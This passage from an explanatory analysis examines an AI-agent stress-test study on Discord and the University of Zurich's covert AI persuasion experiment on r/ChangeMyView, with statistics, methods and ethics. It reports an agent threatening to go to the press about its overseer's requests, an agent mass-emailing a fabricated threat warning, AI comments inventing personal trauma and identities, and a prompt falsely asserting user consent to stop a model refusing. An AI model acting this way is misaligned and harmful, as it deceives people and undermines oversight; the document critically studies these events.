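The setup also mixed faults of the model with faults of the software around it. According to OpenClaw's security advice, the program is not meant for several users, and untrusted people should not have direct access to its channels. In the later version of the paper, the team acknowledges that it did not follow this advice and calls the result a "homebrewed" system. The findings apply most directly to people who connect a powerful agent to a group chat in the same way.

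Quinn's broken-off answers show how hard it can be to locate a fault. Shapira and colleagues attribute them to interference by Moonshot AI's service, but the software could also have been disrupted by the markers that show where another model's reasoning begins and ends. Of the three broken answers they reproduce, one stopped where Quinn was describing these markers, and another mentioned them shortly before it broke off. Interference remains plausible because the third, about the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, has no such marker, and one of the other two contains a Chinese sentence declining to answer. Moonshot AI has released the model's weights, so researchers could run it on their own computers and see whether the problem persists.

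A controlled follow-up would start every run from an identical copy of the agent's files and change one thing at a time. It could vary:

- the model;
- the agent's permissions and tools, including whether it can delete email;
- whether the request comes from the owner, a colleague or a stranger;
- whether the agent has an explicit rule about requests from other people;
- whether it remembers earlier conversations.

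The researchers would fix the requests, the number of attempts and the definition of failure beforehand. They would include legitimate requests, since an agent that refused everyone would otherwise look perfectly safe. They would also need many runs. Five failures in 50 runs give an estimated failure rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 22%.

Such measurements are feasible. Shapira and colleagues cite *Breaking Agents* (2025), which induced endless loops in agents with a success rate above 80%, and *OpenAgentSafety* (2026), which tests agents with real tools on more than 350 tasks in isolated environments. But a fixed set of tasks leaves little room for situations its designers didn't anticipate, such as a holiday on which agents try to shut each other down.

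### Who had agreed to take part

The volunteers knew they were testing AI agents, and nearly everyone shown talking to an agent in the paper is also one of its authors. Researchers therefore had far clearer agreement from the volunteers than from the Reddit users and Moltbook owners in the earlier studies. The paper says that participation was voluntary, but its ethics statement is about the concentration of power over AI and does not mention informed consent or review by an ethics board.

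People who agree to test an agent have not necessarily agreed to everything it might do. Ash published the names of the six researchers on Moltbook as well as on Discord. The agents had also sent greeting emails to lab members before the team opened the study to everyone, so some people may have heard from an agent before they had agreed to anything. The test of Jarvis was more careful, because the bank account and social security number that Jarvis disclosed belonged to an invented man.

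The agents could reach people outside the private Discord servers. Ash described the incident with the secret on Moltbook, where another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Acquaintances outside the lab told the team about the listing. According to Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, one agent learned from a web search that David Bau ran the lab, and another threatened to go to the press about what he had asked it to do. Futurism does not report that the agent contacted a journalist.

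The most serious case came on 19 February, after the two weeks ended and four days before Shapira and colleagues released the paper. Posing as Wendler, Shapira told Ash that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm him and all Jews. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so she probably had no real person in mind. She asked Ash to warn all its email contacts and have other agents write about the threat on Moltbook.

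Ash emailed its full mailing list and others, and within minutes participants were asking Shapira about the message. Moltbook had suspended Ash's account for an unrelated reason, so Ash could not publish its post there. However, according to the label on the published session log, Ash contacted more than 52 agents. The team ran only six, so most of these must have belonged to other people, and nothing in the paper suggests that those people had agreed to take part.

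The team recruited informed volunteers, but this did not limit whom the agents could write to. The team could have tested the same behaviour by allowing outgoing messages only to people who had agreed to receive them, and by giving Ash a private copy of Moltbook. Without these restrictions, it was an unrelated suspension that kept a false warning of violence off a public site.

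## The r/ChangeMyView experiment and what its numbers support

Unlike the people who tested the agents on Discord, members of r/ChangeMyView didn't know they were dealing with AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that looked like ordinary members', to find out how often AI could change people's minds in an everyday debate. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, which was one of the criticisms that Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported after the experiment became public.

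The team's best-known claim is that the AI comments changed views three to six times as often as human comments did. The team later decided not to publish its results, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The main account is therefore an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, whose counts are interim because the team wrote it while the experiment was still running.

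The experiment had higher ecological validity than most research on AI persuasion, in which researchers pay people to discuss assigned topics. Posters on r/ChangeMyView were defending their own opinions.

### How a comment reached the forum

The team's software handled each new post in several steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, excluded posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, because the training data of at least one of the models ended there.
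2. The software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, keeping the groups similar in topic and readability.
3. In the personalised condition only, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The models wrote 16 draft replies.
5. A language model judged the drafts in a knockout tournament.
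6. A researcher checked for harmful or unethical content.
7. An account posted the winning draft after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes and always between 10 minutes and three hours.

In the generic condition, the models received only the title and text of the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the inferred attributes. Both conditions used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In the community-aligned condition, all the drafts came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

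The experiment therefore tested a whole system, including the judge and the researcher who could stop a comment. The abstract doesn't report how many comments the researchers stopped. Its main results are these:

| Condition | Share of comments earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.18 | 0.13–0.25 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
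| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12–0.23 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 0.09 | 0.05–0.14 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | – | – |

The percentiles compare each condition's average with the records of individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts were the members who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

### Three to six times as persuasive as whom?

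The arithmetic behind the claim is correct. The human rate was 0.027 before rounding, so the AI rates were 3.3 to 6.7 times as high. However, the comparison between AI and people is observational, even though the experiment was randomised. The experiment randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but not to AI or human replies, and the human rate comes from whoever happened to comment.

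A judge also picked each AI comment from 16 drafts, whereas the human comments went through no such selection. If the judge always picked the most persuasive draft, that draft would on average be at about the 94th percentile (16/17) of what the models could write. The experiment then compared these comments with ordinary human ones, including some typed in a minute. Munger similarly objects in *do not worry about ethical implications* that the comparison controls for neither truth nor effort, and that very few people would put as much work into a comment as the system did.

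For a closer comparison, the team could have run the same judge on 16 human comments from one thread and recorded how often the comment it picked had earned a delta. Many threads are long enough for this. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in the forum's threads from 2013 to 2015, reports an average of about 50 comments and 0.57 deltas per post. At that ratio, a low delta rate for each human comment was almost inevitable.

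Selection probably explains only part of the gap. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 consenting British adults discuss political issues with AI systems, and measured their opinions on a 100-point scale. In some conversations, a second model chose the most promising of 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models the researchers had trained for conversation, but only 0.6 points to that of commercial models such as GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' possible replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. The second model had learned from real changes of opinion, so it was probably a better judge than a language model without such training.

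The comparison with expert users is harder to dismiss, because they had shown that they could win deltas. They could also choose threads where they had something to contribute, whereas the system had to answer whatever post it was assigned. But the system's percentile rank is uncertain. The interval for personalised comments extends down to 0.13, and a true rate of 0.13 would fall between the 75th percentile among expert users (0.09) and the 96th or 97th (0.168). The abstract describes the result as close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI, but a ranking of Reddit users is weak evidence for that claim.

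The team scored the human baseline in a way that favoured the human side. The baseline covers only direct replies to the post, and counts a reply as persuasive if a delta appears anywhere in the discussion below it. In a thread on teachers' pay that the abstract reproduces, one direct reply accuses the poster of "free market neoliberal thinking" and gets a rebuttal. A later comment beneath it earns a delta, so the direct reply counts as persuasive. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* uses a stricter rule and counts only deltas given to the direct reply itself. The abstract does not specify whether AI comments also got credit for deltas further down.

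The team also reports that its results held after accounting for how soon each comment followed the post, since early replies are more likely to be read. The system's comments very probably did better than the average comment, but the experiment cannot show how much better they would have done than comments from a person making a comparable effort.

### The 583 deleted posts

The AI accounts had commented on 1,061 posts when the abstract was written. The team excluded all posts that were later deleted, which left 478. The rates in the table therefore omit 583 posts, or 55% of the total.

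The abstract gives rates but no counts of deltas, so any estimate of the total needs an assumption about the size of the groups. If the 478 posts were divided equally, each condition had about 159:

159.3 × (0.180 + 0.168 + 0.090) ≈ 70 deltas

The published confidence intervals are about as wide as groups of this size would produce, so the assumption is reasonable. Seventy deltas in 478 posts is a rate of 15%. If none of the dropped posts had earned a delta, the rate for everything the accounts commented on would be much lower:

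70 / 1,061 ≈ 6.6%

Under the same assumptions, the rates would be 8.1% for personalised comments, 7.6% for generic ones and 4.1% for community-aligned ones, or between 1.5 and 3 times the human baseline. This worst case may understate the AI's advantage, because the team doesn't explain in the abstract how it treated deleted posts in the baseline. If it excluded them there too, putting them back would also lower the human rate, and the ratio might hardly change.

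Excluding deleted posts makes sense if the rate is meant to measure how persuasive the comments were to people who read them, because a poster who deletes a post soon after writing it may never have read the reply. But the deletions happened after the AI had commented. Some posters might have deleted their posts because the reply upset them, which would remove failures from the data, or because it convinced them and they no longer believed what they had written, which would remove successes. Such deletions could distort even the randomised comparisons if they were more common in one condition. Deletion counts by condition would have helped readers judge this, but the abstract does not give them.

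*We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, an article in the University of Melbourne's *Pursuit*, criticises the team for not controlling for deleted posts, among other things. The team did account for them, but it did so by discarding more than half of its observations.

### Did personal information help?

The comparison between personalised and generic comments was randomised, and many of the worries about the experiment concerned personalisation. The difference between the two rates was tiny:

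0.180 − 0.168 = 0.012

With about 159 posts in each group, the standard error of this difference is

√(0.180 × 0.820 / 159.3 + 0.168 × 0.832 / 159.3) ≈ 0.042

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.08, either side of the estimated difference of 0.01, so personalisation might have lowered the rate by seven percentage points or raised it by nearly ten. The team would have needed roughly 16,000 posts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.012.

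This does not support the idea that guessing people's age and politics made the AI more persuasive, but it is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is much better evidence for conversations about politics. They tried several kinds of personalisation, using opinions and personal details that participants had supplied, which should be more accurate than guesses from a posting history. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the change in opinion (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point.

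The evidence that community-aligned comments won deltas at a lower rate is a little stronger. They trailed the personalised comments by 0.09, plus or minus 0.07, and the generic ones by 0.08, plus or minus 0.07. Training a model on comments that had won deltas seems to have made it less likely to win them. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain from training open models on the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. Successful comments contain much that had nothing to do with their success, and a model trained to copy them learns that too. But the community-aligned comments came from GPT-4o alone, while the other two conditions used three models, so the mix of models could also explain the difference.

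### Why 137 deltas in 1,783 comments is a different measure

The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the AI accounts, a rate of 7.7%. This does not contradict the abstract's 17 and 18%, which cover only posts that had not been deleted, up to the date when the team wrote the abstract. The Decoder's totals cover every comment from the accounts, including later comments and those under deleted posts. They also count multiple comments in the same thread separately, while the abstract's rates count each post once.

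| What is counted | Deltas | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comments on surviving posts | About 70 (estimate) | 478 posts | 15% |
| The same deltas over all posts in the abstract | About 70 (estimate) | 1,061 posts | 6.6% |
| All comments by the AI accounts | 137 | 1,783 comments | 7.7% |
| Human comments, 2013–2015 | 11,643 | 1,017,724 comments | 1.1% |
| Human comments on social and political posts, over nine years | 38,165 | 3,690,687 comments | 1.0% |

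The last row comes from *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022). It and the row from *ARGUS* include replies deep inside a discussion, many of which are not attempts to change the poster's view, so the Zurich team was right to restrict its baseline to direct replies. A less careful writer could report an AI advantage of more than seven to one by comparing 7.7% with 1.0%, or of less than three to one by comparing the worst-case 6.6% with the baseline of 2.7%.

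The larger total helps narrow down the effect of the deleted posts. Even if all 137 deltas had come from the 1,061 posts in the abstract, with at most one per post, the rate would have been 12.9%. So if the reported total is complete, the true rate across those posts is between about 6.6% and 12.9%, compared with 15% for surviving posts.

### What the AI comments contained

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them, written by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. They had another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, label the techniques in each comment:

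| Technique | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement or correction | 93.3% |
| Reference to an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
| Concession or partial agreement | 72.6% |
| Claim of direct personal experience | 64.7% |
| Reference to somebody's identity | 46.1% |
| Claim to an identity of the writer's own | 42.9% |
| Claim to formal qualifications | 3.9% |

The typical comment disagreed with the poster, conceded something and cited evidence, much as a competent human debater would. But an AI wrote the comments, so every claim of personal experience was false. If the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the comments contained such a claim.

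Some of these claims were trivial and others very serious. In one comment that Jaidka and Ahmed reproduce, the writer claims to work in tech and to have met construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that, in a thread about sexual violence against men, described being raped at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another account wrote as a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder, an account arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy claimed to have been a surrogate.

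The Decoder suggests that the invented identities belonged to the personalised condition. The released comments aren't labelled by condition, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the three conditions were about equal in size, a third of the comments were personalised, yet 42.9% claimed an identity. Some of the invented identities must therefore have appeared in the other conditions, unless the identity labels are badly wrong. This may also help explain why personalisation made so little difference, since a model can invent a moving story without being given the poster's age.

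The labels have weaknesses. Jaidka and Ahmed define one category as references to the poster's own identity, but the phrases marked in their examples include "Teenagers" and "American tourists", which are groups under discussion. The 46.1% figure therefore probably exaggerates how often comments targeted the poster. They also name confirmation bias among the most common flaws in the comments' reasoning, but it ranks fifth of eight in their table, appearing in 24.4% of comments. The researchers used 400 of the reasoning labels to improve their instructions to the model, and two people then checked the same 400 and agreed with about 95% of them. For the identity labels, the researchers reviewed 100 cases and found no systematic errors.

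Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI used authority and disagreement far more than people on the forum do. Their figures for people come from two earlier studies of other comments, so differences in topic or method may explain some of the gap. They say that comparing the AI's comments with human comments from the same threads is a priority for future work.

The invented experiences change what the delta rates measure. An honest member arguing about surrogacy can cite research, but can claim to have carried a child for another couple only if it is true. The AI could invent the ideal personal experience for any thread. Its success may therefore owe as much to false testimony as to argument, and the experiment had no condition without false testimony. This is a serious problem for any claim that AI argues better than people, but it matters little to concerns about covert influence campaigns,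 because their operators would lie too.

It is also unclear whether lying helped. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and found that it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. However, a made-up trauma could work quite differently from made-up statistics, because it would be rather callous for a poster to challenge a stranger's account of being raped the way they might challenge a statistic.

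The comments are also poor evidence of how the models behave by default. The team instructed the models not to worry about ethics, and the archive contains only comments that were written under those instructions and passed the judge. Testing whether GPT-4o invents a biography without encouragement would require running it on the same posts with a neutral prompt.

### What a delta records

A poster who awards a delta is the person who held the opinion in question, unlike the graders in OpenAI's earlier test. *Winning Arguments* (2016), the source of the dataset used in much of the research on this forum, explains that the poster must also describe why and how their view changed, and that a bot confirms the award.

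A delta can mark only a small change of view. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their view from those who qualify it and those who merely acknowledge a good point, but the delta is the same in all three cases. In the thread on teachers' pay, the poster gives one for help in considering "factors that I previously ignored", but never says that teachers of scarce subjects should not be paid more. Deltas can also miss real changes, because someone who becomes slightly less certain may not award one. Readers other than the poster can give deltas too. *Winning Arguments* excluded these, but it is unclear from the Zurich abstract whether that study did the same.

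Some posters may also have awarded deltas out of sympathy, or to end an uncomfortable exchange, when a commenter claimed to be a survivor of sexual assault. This is speculation, but researchers could test it with the archive by comparing the explanations posters gave under comments with and without such claims.

The researchers did not follow up with posters, so we don't know whether their views stayed changed. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the changes of view marked by deltas faded at the same rate, most of the effect would be gone within a month. The comparison is loose, because people who publicly explain why they changed their minds may be more committed to the change than survey participants who move a slider.

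Pursuit raises the possibility that the AI was sometimes persuading other AI. Researchers who use old archives can avoid this problem. *I understand your perspective* (2026), for instance, analyses only posts from before 2016, when no language model could have written them. The 2024 experiment could not rule out AI posters this way, and its abstract describes no check on whether the posters were human.

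The best available figures suggest the problem was small. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. At that rate, about 12 of the 478 posts would have been machine-written. Even if all 12 had earned a delta, the other 466 would have earned about 58 deltas, a rate of 12%. The estimate covers all of Reddit, ends before the experiment began and may miss AI text that people edited, so the true share on r/ChangeMyView could have been higher.

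*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that machine-written comments had not increased faster in forums where people seek information than in other forums. That is mildly reassuring about Reddit, but it does not establish what share of comments in any particular forum is machine-written. In any case, some people use AI to write a post and then read the replies themselves, so their deltas would still record a human reaction.

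### Persuasion experiments with consent

Researchers have since answered several of the same questions with people who agreed to take part. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports an experiment in which 900 participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about the participant they were debating. When GPT-4 had this information and the two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Unlike the Zurich team, these researchers randomly assigned participants to a human or an AI opponent, so the experiment itself compared the two.

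The human opponents in that study were not specialists, so it did not show whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants gave informed consent and rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text conversation. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

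The human persuaders had every incentive to do well. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. This was a far more demanding comparison than the average comment on Reddit, and the AI still won:

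| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against a slowed-down AI | 0.0 | −1.7 to 1.6 |

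In the last row, the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. The limits reduced the checkable claims in an average conversation from about 37 to 12, and the AI's advantage disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI was more persuasive mainly because it could supply more information in the time available.

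The evidence for that explanation is fairly good, but part of it is correlational. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The slowed-down AI also differed in length, speed and how human it seemed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of claims. The 2025 study also supports the explanation. In it, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an instruction to provide facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

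More information was not always more accurate. In the 2025 study, instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied. The same could well be true on r/ChangeMyView, where three-quarters of the AI comments referred to outside sources, but nobody seems to have checked how many of those references were correct.

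The effects shrank with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, the AI increased donations to Save the Children, relative to the control group, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A delta awarded on the day of the argument does not measure whether persuasion lasts or affects later behavior.

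The consented experiments give better evidence on the general questions than the Reddit experiment did. They show that AI can out-persuade skilled people in a live text conversation, that personal information adds little, and that much of the effect fades. They also show that participants can give consent without learning in advance whether they will talk to a machine. Telling people that a study is about persuasion may change how they respond, but this would affect both the AI and the human groups.

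Neither study reproduces the setting of r/ChangeMyView. Participants in both were paid to read what their partner wrote, while a poster on r/ChangeMyView can ignore a comment in favour of 49 others. The AI accounts there posted 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, which suggests they seldom continued a discussion. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, so the Reddit comments should have been at a disadvantage in this respect.

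A forum should also remove much of the AI's speed advantage. A debater in a live chat has a minute or two to type, but a Reddit user can spend an evening on a reply and fill it with links. If the amount of information explains the AI's success, a motivated person should come closer to matching the AI on a forum. The reported gap on Reddit may have been so large because most members have no prize to compete for.

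The abstract reports that no user raised the suspicion during the experiment that AI had written the comments, and treats this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But nobody asked the users, and someone who suspects a bot may move on without saying so. A member who saw one suspicious comment would also have had little reason to connect it with hundreds of others from different accounts.

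Neither deltas nor votes can show how many readers who never comment were persuaded. The AI accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation based on votes, so other people evidently read the comments and liked them. But these silent readers may have been persuaded in far greater numbers than the posters, or hardly at all. Studying the effect of invented identities, by contrast, does not require a forum. Researchers could randomly give an AI persuader a false biography or none, in conversations with people who have agreed to a study that may involve deception, and tell them the truth afterwards.

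## Consent and harm in the r/ChangeMyView experiment

On 26 April 2025, members of r/ChangeMyView learned from a post by their moderators that researchers had been using AI accounts to argue with them. By then the researchers had finished collecting data and drafted their results. A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan a year earlier, so the dispute has been about ethics review as well as the researchers' conduct.

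### From ethics review to formal warning

The Ethics Committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan for the experiment in April 2024. The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding.

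The researchers later said that the committee had approved their approach and acknowledged that prior consent was impractical (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). That could be consistent with the advice to inform people "as much as possible", but it is hard to reconcile with the advice about rules, because r/ChangeMyView forbids undisclosed AI comments.

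The lead researcher left the university in September 2024, before starting the experiment, according to the university's account in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. During the experiment, the team switched from the values-based arguments that the committee had reviewed to personalised and fine-tuned ones. The moderators say in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the team did not consult the committee about this change. The researchers had cited a provision that let them submit a group of studies before defining the details of each.

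The researchers wrote to the moderators after the experiment had ended, on 17 March 2025 according to Jaidka and Ahmed. They called it a disclosure step in an approved study, and sent a draft of the results and a list of accounts. They apologised for breaking the rule on AI but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that they also asked to debrief the members. One moderator said the researchers seemed surprised by the negative reaction. The moderators wanted an apology to the community and a promise not to publish, but the researchers refused.

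The moderators then complained to the university. They asked it to advise against publication, review how the study had been approved, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission before any future study that interacts with users. The ethics commission replied that it had investigated carefully and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It promised to coordinate with communities before future experiments. But it said it had no power to stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. The moderators waited for this reply before telling members about the experiment.

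Two days after their post, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing unspecified "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university told reporters that it would investigate and that the researchers had chosen not to publish. The researchers now offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

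No further sanction seems to have become public. Jaidka and Ahmed's June 2026 summary of the affair mentions the warning, the bans and the removal of the draft, but no lawsuit and no findings from the university's later investigation. The university warned the principal investigator, yet it told Swissinfo that none of its researchers or students were engaged in the project while it ran, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. It has named nobody, so it is unclear whether the principal investigator was the lead researcher who had left.

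### The researchers' defence

The researchers' main justification was that society urgently needs to know how persuasive AI is. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research. But the importance of a question does not justify every way of investigating it, and experiments whose participants consented have since answered much of this question. Flaws in the design also reduce the social value that could justify the deception. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, called the study's scientific quality "more than dubious".

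The moderators also overstated their case when they said the research showed nothing new. They cited OpenAI's test on stored threads from the forum. That method was safer, but it could not show whether the people who held the opinions would say they had changed their minds.

The researchers also argued that the risk was low because none of the comments advocated harmful positions. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, applies a stricter test in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She holds that a low-risk study exposes people only to the sort of risk they face in daily life, and that something the AI wrote could have humiliated or distressed a forum member. She thinks that with an AI posing as a trauma therapist, the study would probably not have been low-risk.

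In a medical challenge study, doctors deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease. According to Sen and colleagues, they should use the lowest dose that works and monitor volunteers closely during and after the study. The Zurich team could have taken similar precautions by forbidding invented trauma and asking posters how the exchange had affected them. Without any follow-up, it had little basis for saying that the harm was small.

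The experiment's main safeguard was that a researcher read every comment before it was posted, which makes some of the comments harder to excuse. In a thread about sexual violence against men, an account posing as a survivor wrote that he was "not especially traumatized" and was tired of hearing demands for equal time for male issues. If the team checked everything, a researcher approved this comment, which 404 Media published in full. A reviewer can catch an insult or a call to violence but cannot know whether a reader is also a survivor.

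The researchers' argument against disclosure is the hardest to answer. They said that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that experiments with consent lack ecological validity because participants know someone may be trying to persuade them. People do behave differently when they know they are being studied. But this objection applies less to r/ChangeMyView than to almost any other forum, because its members post in order to be persuaded. The researchers themselves described it as a place where people ask for arguments against their views. Members did not know that an AI might be writing those arguments.

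Researchers can obtain consent without telling participants whether a persuader is a human or an AI, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants consented beforehand and learned at the debriefing who or what each persuader had been. Such methods lose some realism because they cannot reproduce ordinary use of Reddit, but they show that participants can be unaware of a persuader's identity while knowing that they are in a study.

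Asking the moderators would not have alerted the posters either. The moderators say they would have refused, which might explain why the team did not ask, but expecting a refusal is not a methodological reason not to ask. The team could have approached another forum or built its own, although a new forum might have attracted too few people.

### If covert persuasion already happens

Some defenders assume that forums are already full of bots. One reader commenting on Retraction Watch argued that members' trust was already misplaced. Another suggested that the experiment added little harm if the forum already contained manipulation at least as bad. The premise has some support. Jaidka and Ahmed cite reports of covert campaigns that used language models to write comments and create fake personas, some of which attracted little attention. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A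 Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) says companies are likely running many more unethical experiments with even less oversight.

However, the Coalition draws the opposite conclusion and calls on companies to disclose their experiments. Manipulation by others makes the research more urgent but does not give anyone permission to do the same. Defenders who argue that the experiment added little harm also need evidence about this particular forum, and they have offered none.

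Reddit had some defence against the experiment's accounts. According to Ho, it shadow-banned 21 of the team's initial 34 accounts (62%) within two weeks, so other members could no longer see their posts. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. The other 13 went on posting for months, so the team's warning that AI accounts could blend into a community is still fair. But a malicious operator using the same methods would have lost most of its accounts early.

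### Four separate wrongs

Critics often condemn the experiment as a single breach of consent, but it involved at least four wrongs, with different victims and different remedies.

| Wrong | Who was affected | How the team could have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| No individual consent | Posters and anyone who replied to the AI accounts | Recruit people who agree to take part |
| False identities | Readers, and people who really have those identities | Forbid the AI to claim personal experience |
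| Profiling from posting history | Posters in the personalised condition | Leave the condition out, or use details that participants supply |
| Broken community rules | The whole forum, including its volunteer moderators | Ask the moderators and accept their answer |

An account that was labelled as a bot and made only honest arguments would have avoided the second wrong and, if the moderators had agreed to it, the fourth. The subreddit's posters would still not have consented to an experiment. Participants can agree beforehand to a study that may deceive them, but they cannot agree on behalf of the people whose identities the AI borrows. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research says the team also wronged the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated. For example, someone who read comments by the invented Black critic of Black Lives Matter may have formed a false idea of what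 Black people think.

Profiling users would have been wrong even if the AI had posted nothing. In instructions reproduced by 404 Media, the team told a model to look for references to college or parenting as clues to age, and to local sports teams, slang and weather as clues to location. The team also told it, falsely, that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. The most likely purpose of this claim was to stop the model from refusing, and whoever wrote it evidently understood that consent would have made the request more acceptable.

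The posts were public, but the system combined what each member had written for different readers into a profile, which it used to try to change that member's mind. Comments personalised with these profiles won deltas at almost the same rate as generic ones.

The fourth wrong was that the researchers did not get the community's permission. Hurst told Horizons that researchers need consent from whoever has authority over a community, as they would from a school's administration before studying its pupils, and that on Reddit this authority is the moderators. One r/ChangeMyView moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to give researchers data and help, especially those who asked first, but that this team had crossed a line by manipulating members instead of observing them. The moderators' permission would have resolved the breach of the forum's rule, but not the breach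 of Reddit's own ban on misleading impersonation.

### Harm to the forum

A forum for changing minds depends on members believing that the person replying means what they say. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots and, if not, whether the forum could still serve its purpose. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that after leaving most other social media, he had joined the forum because it was "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". He felt violated by the experiment, although he thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

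The team considered its presence negligible because it posted only 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily comments, or about 0.2%. But even a few fake comments can do disproportionate damage to trust when members cannot easily identify them. A member who learns that one moving story was invented cannot tell which others were, and may then doubt a real survivor who posts later.

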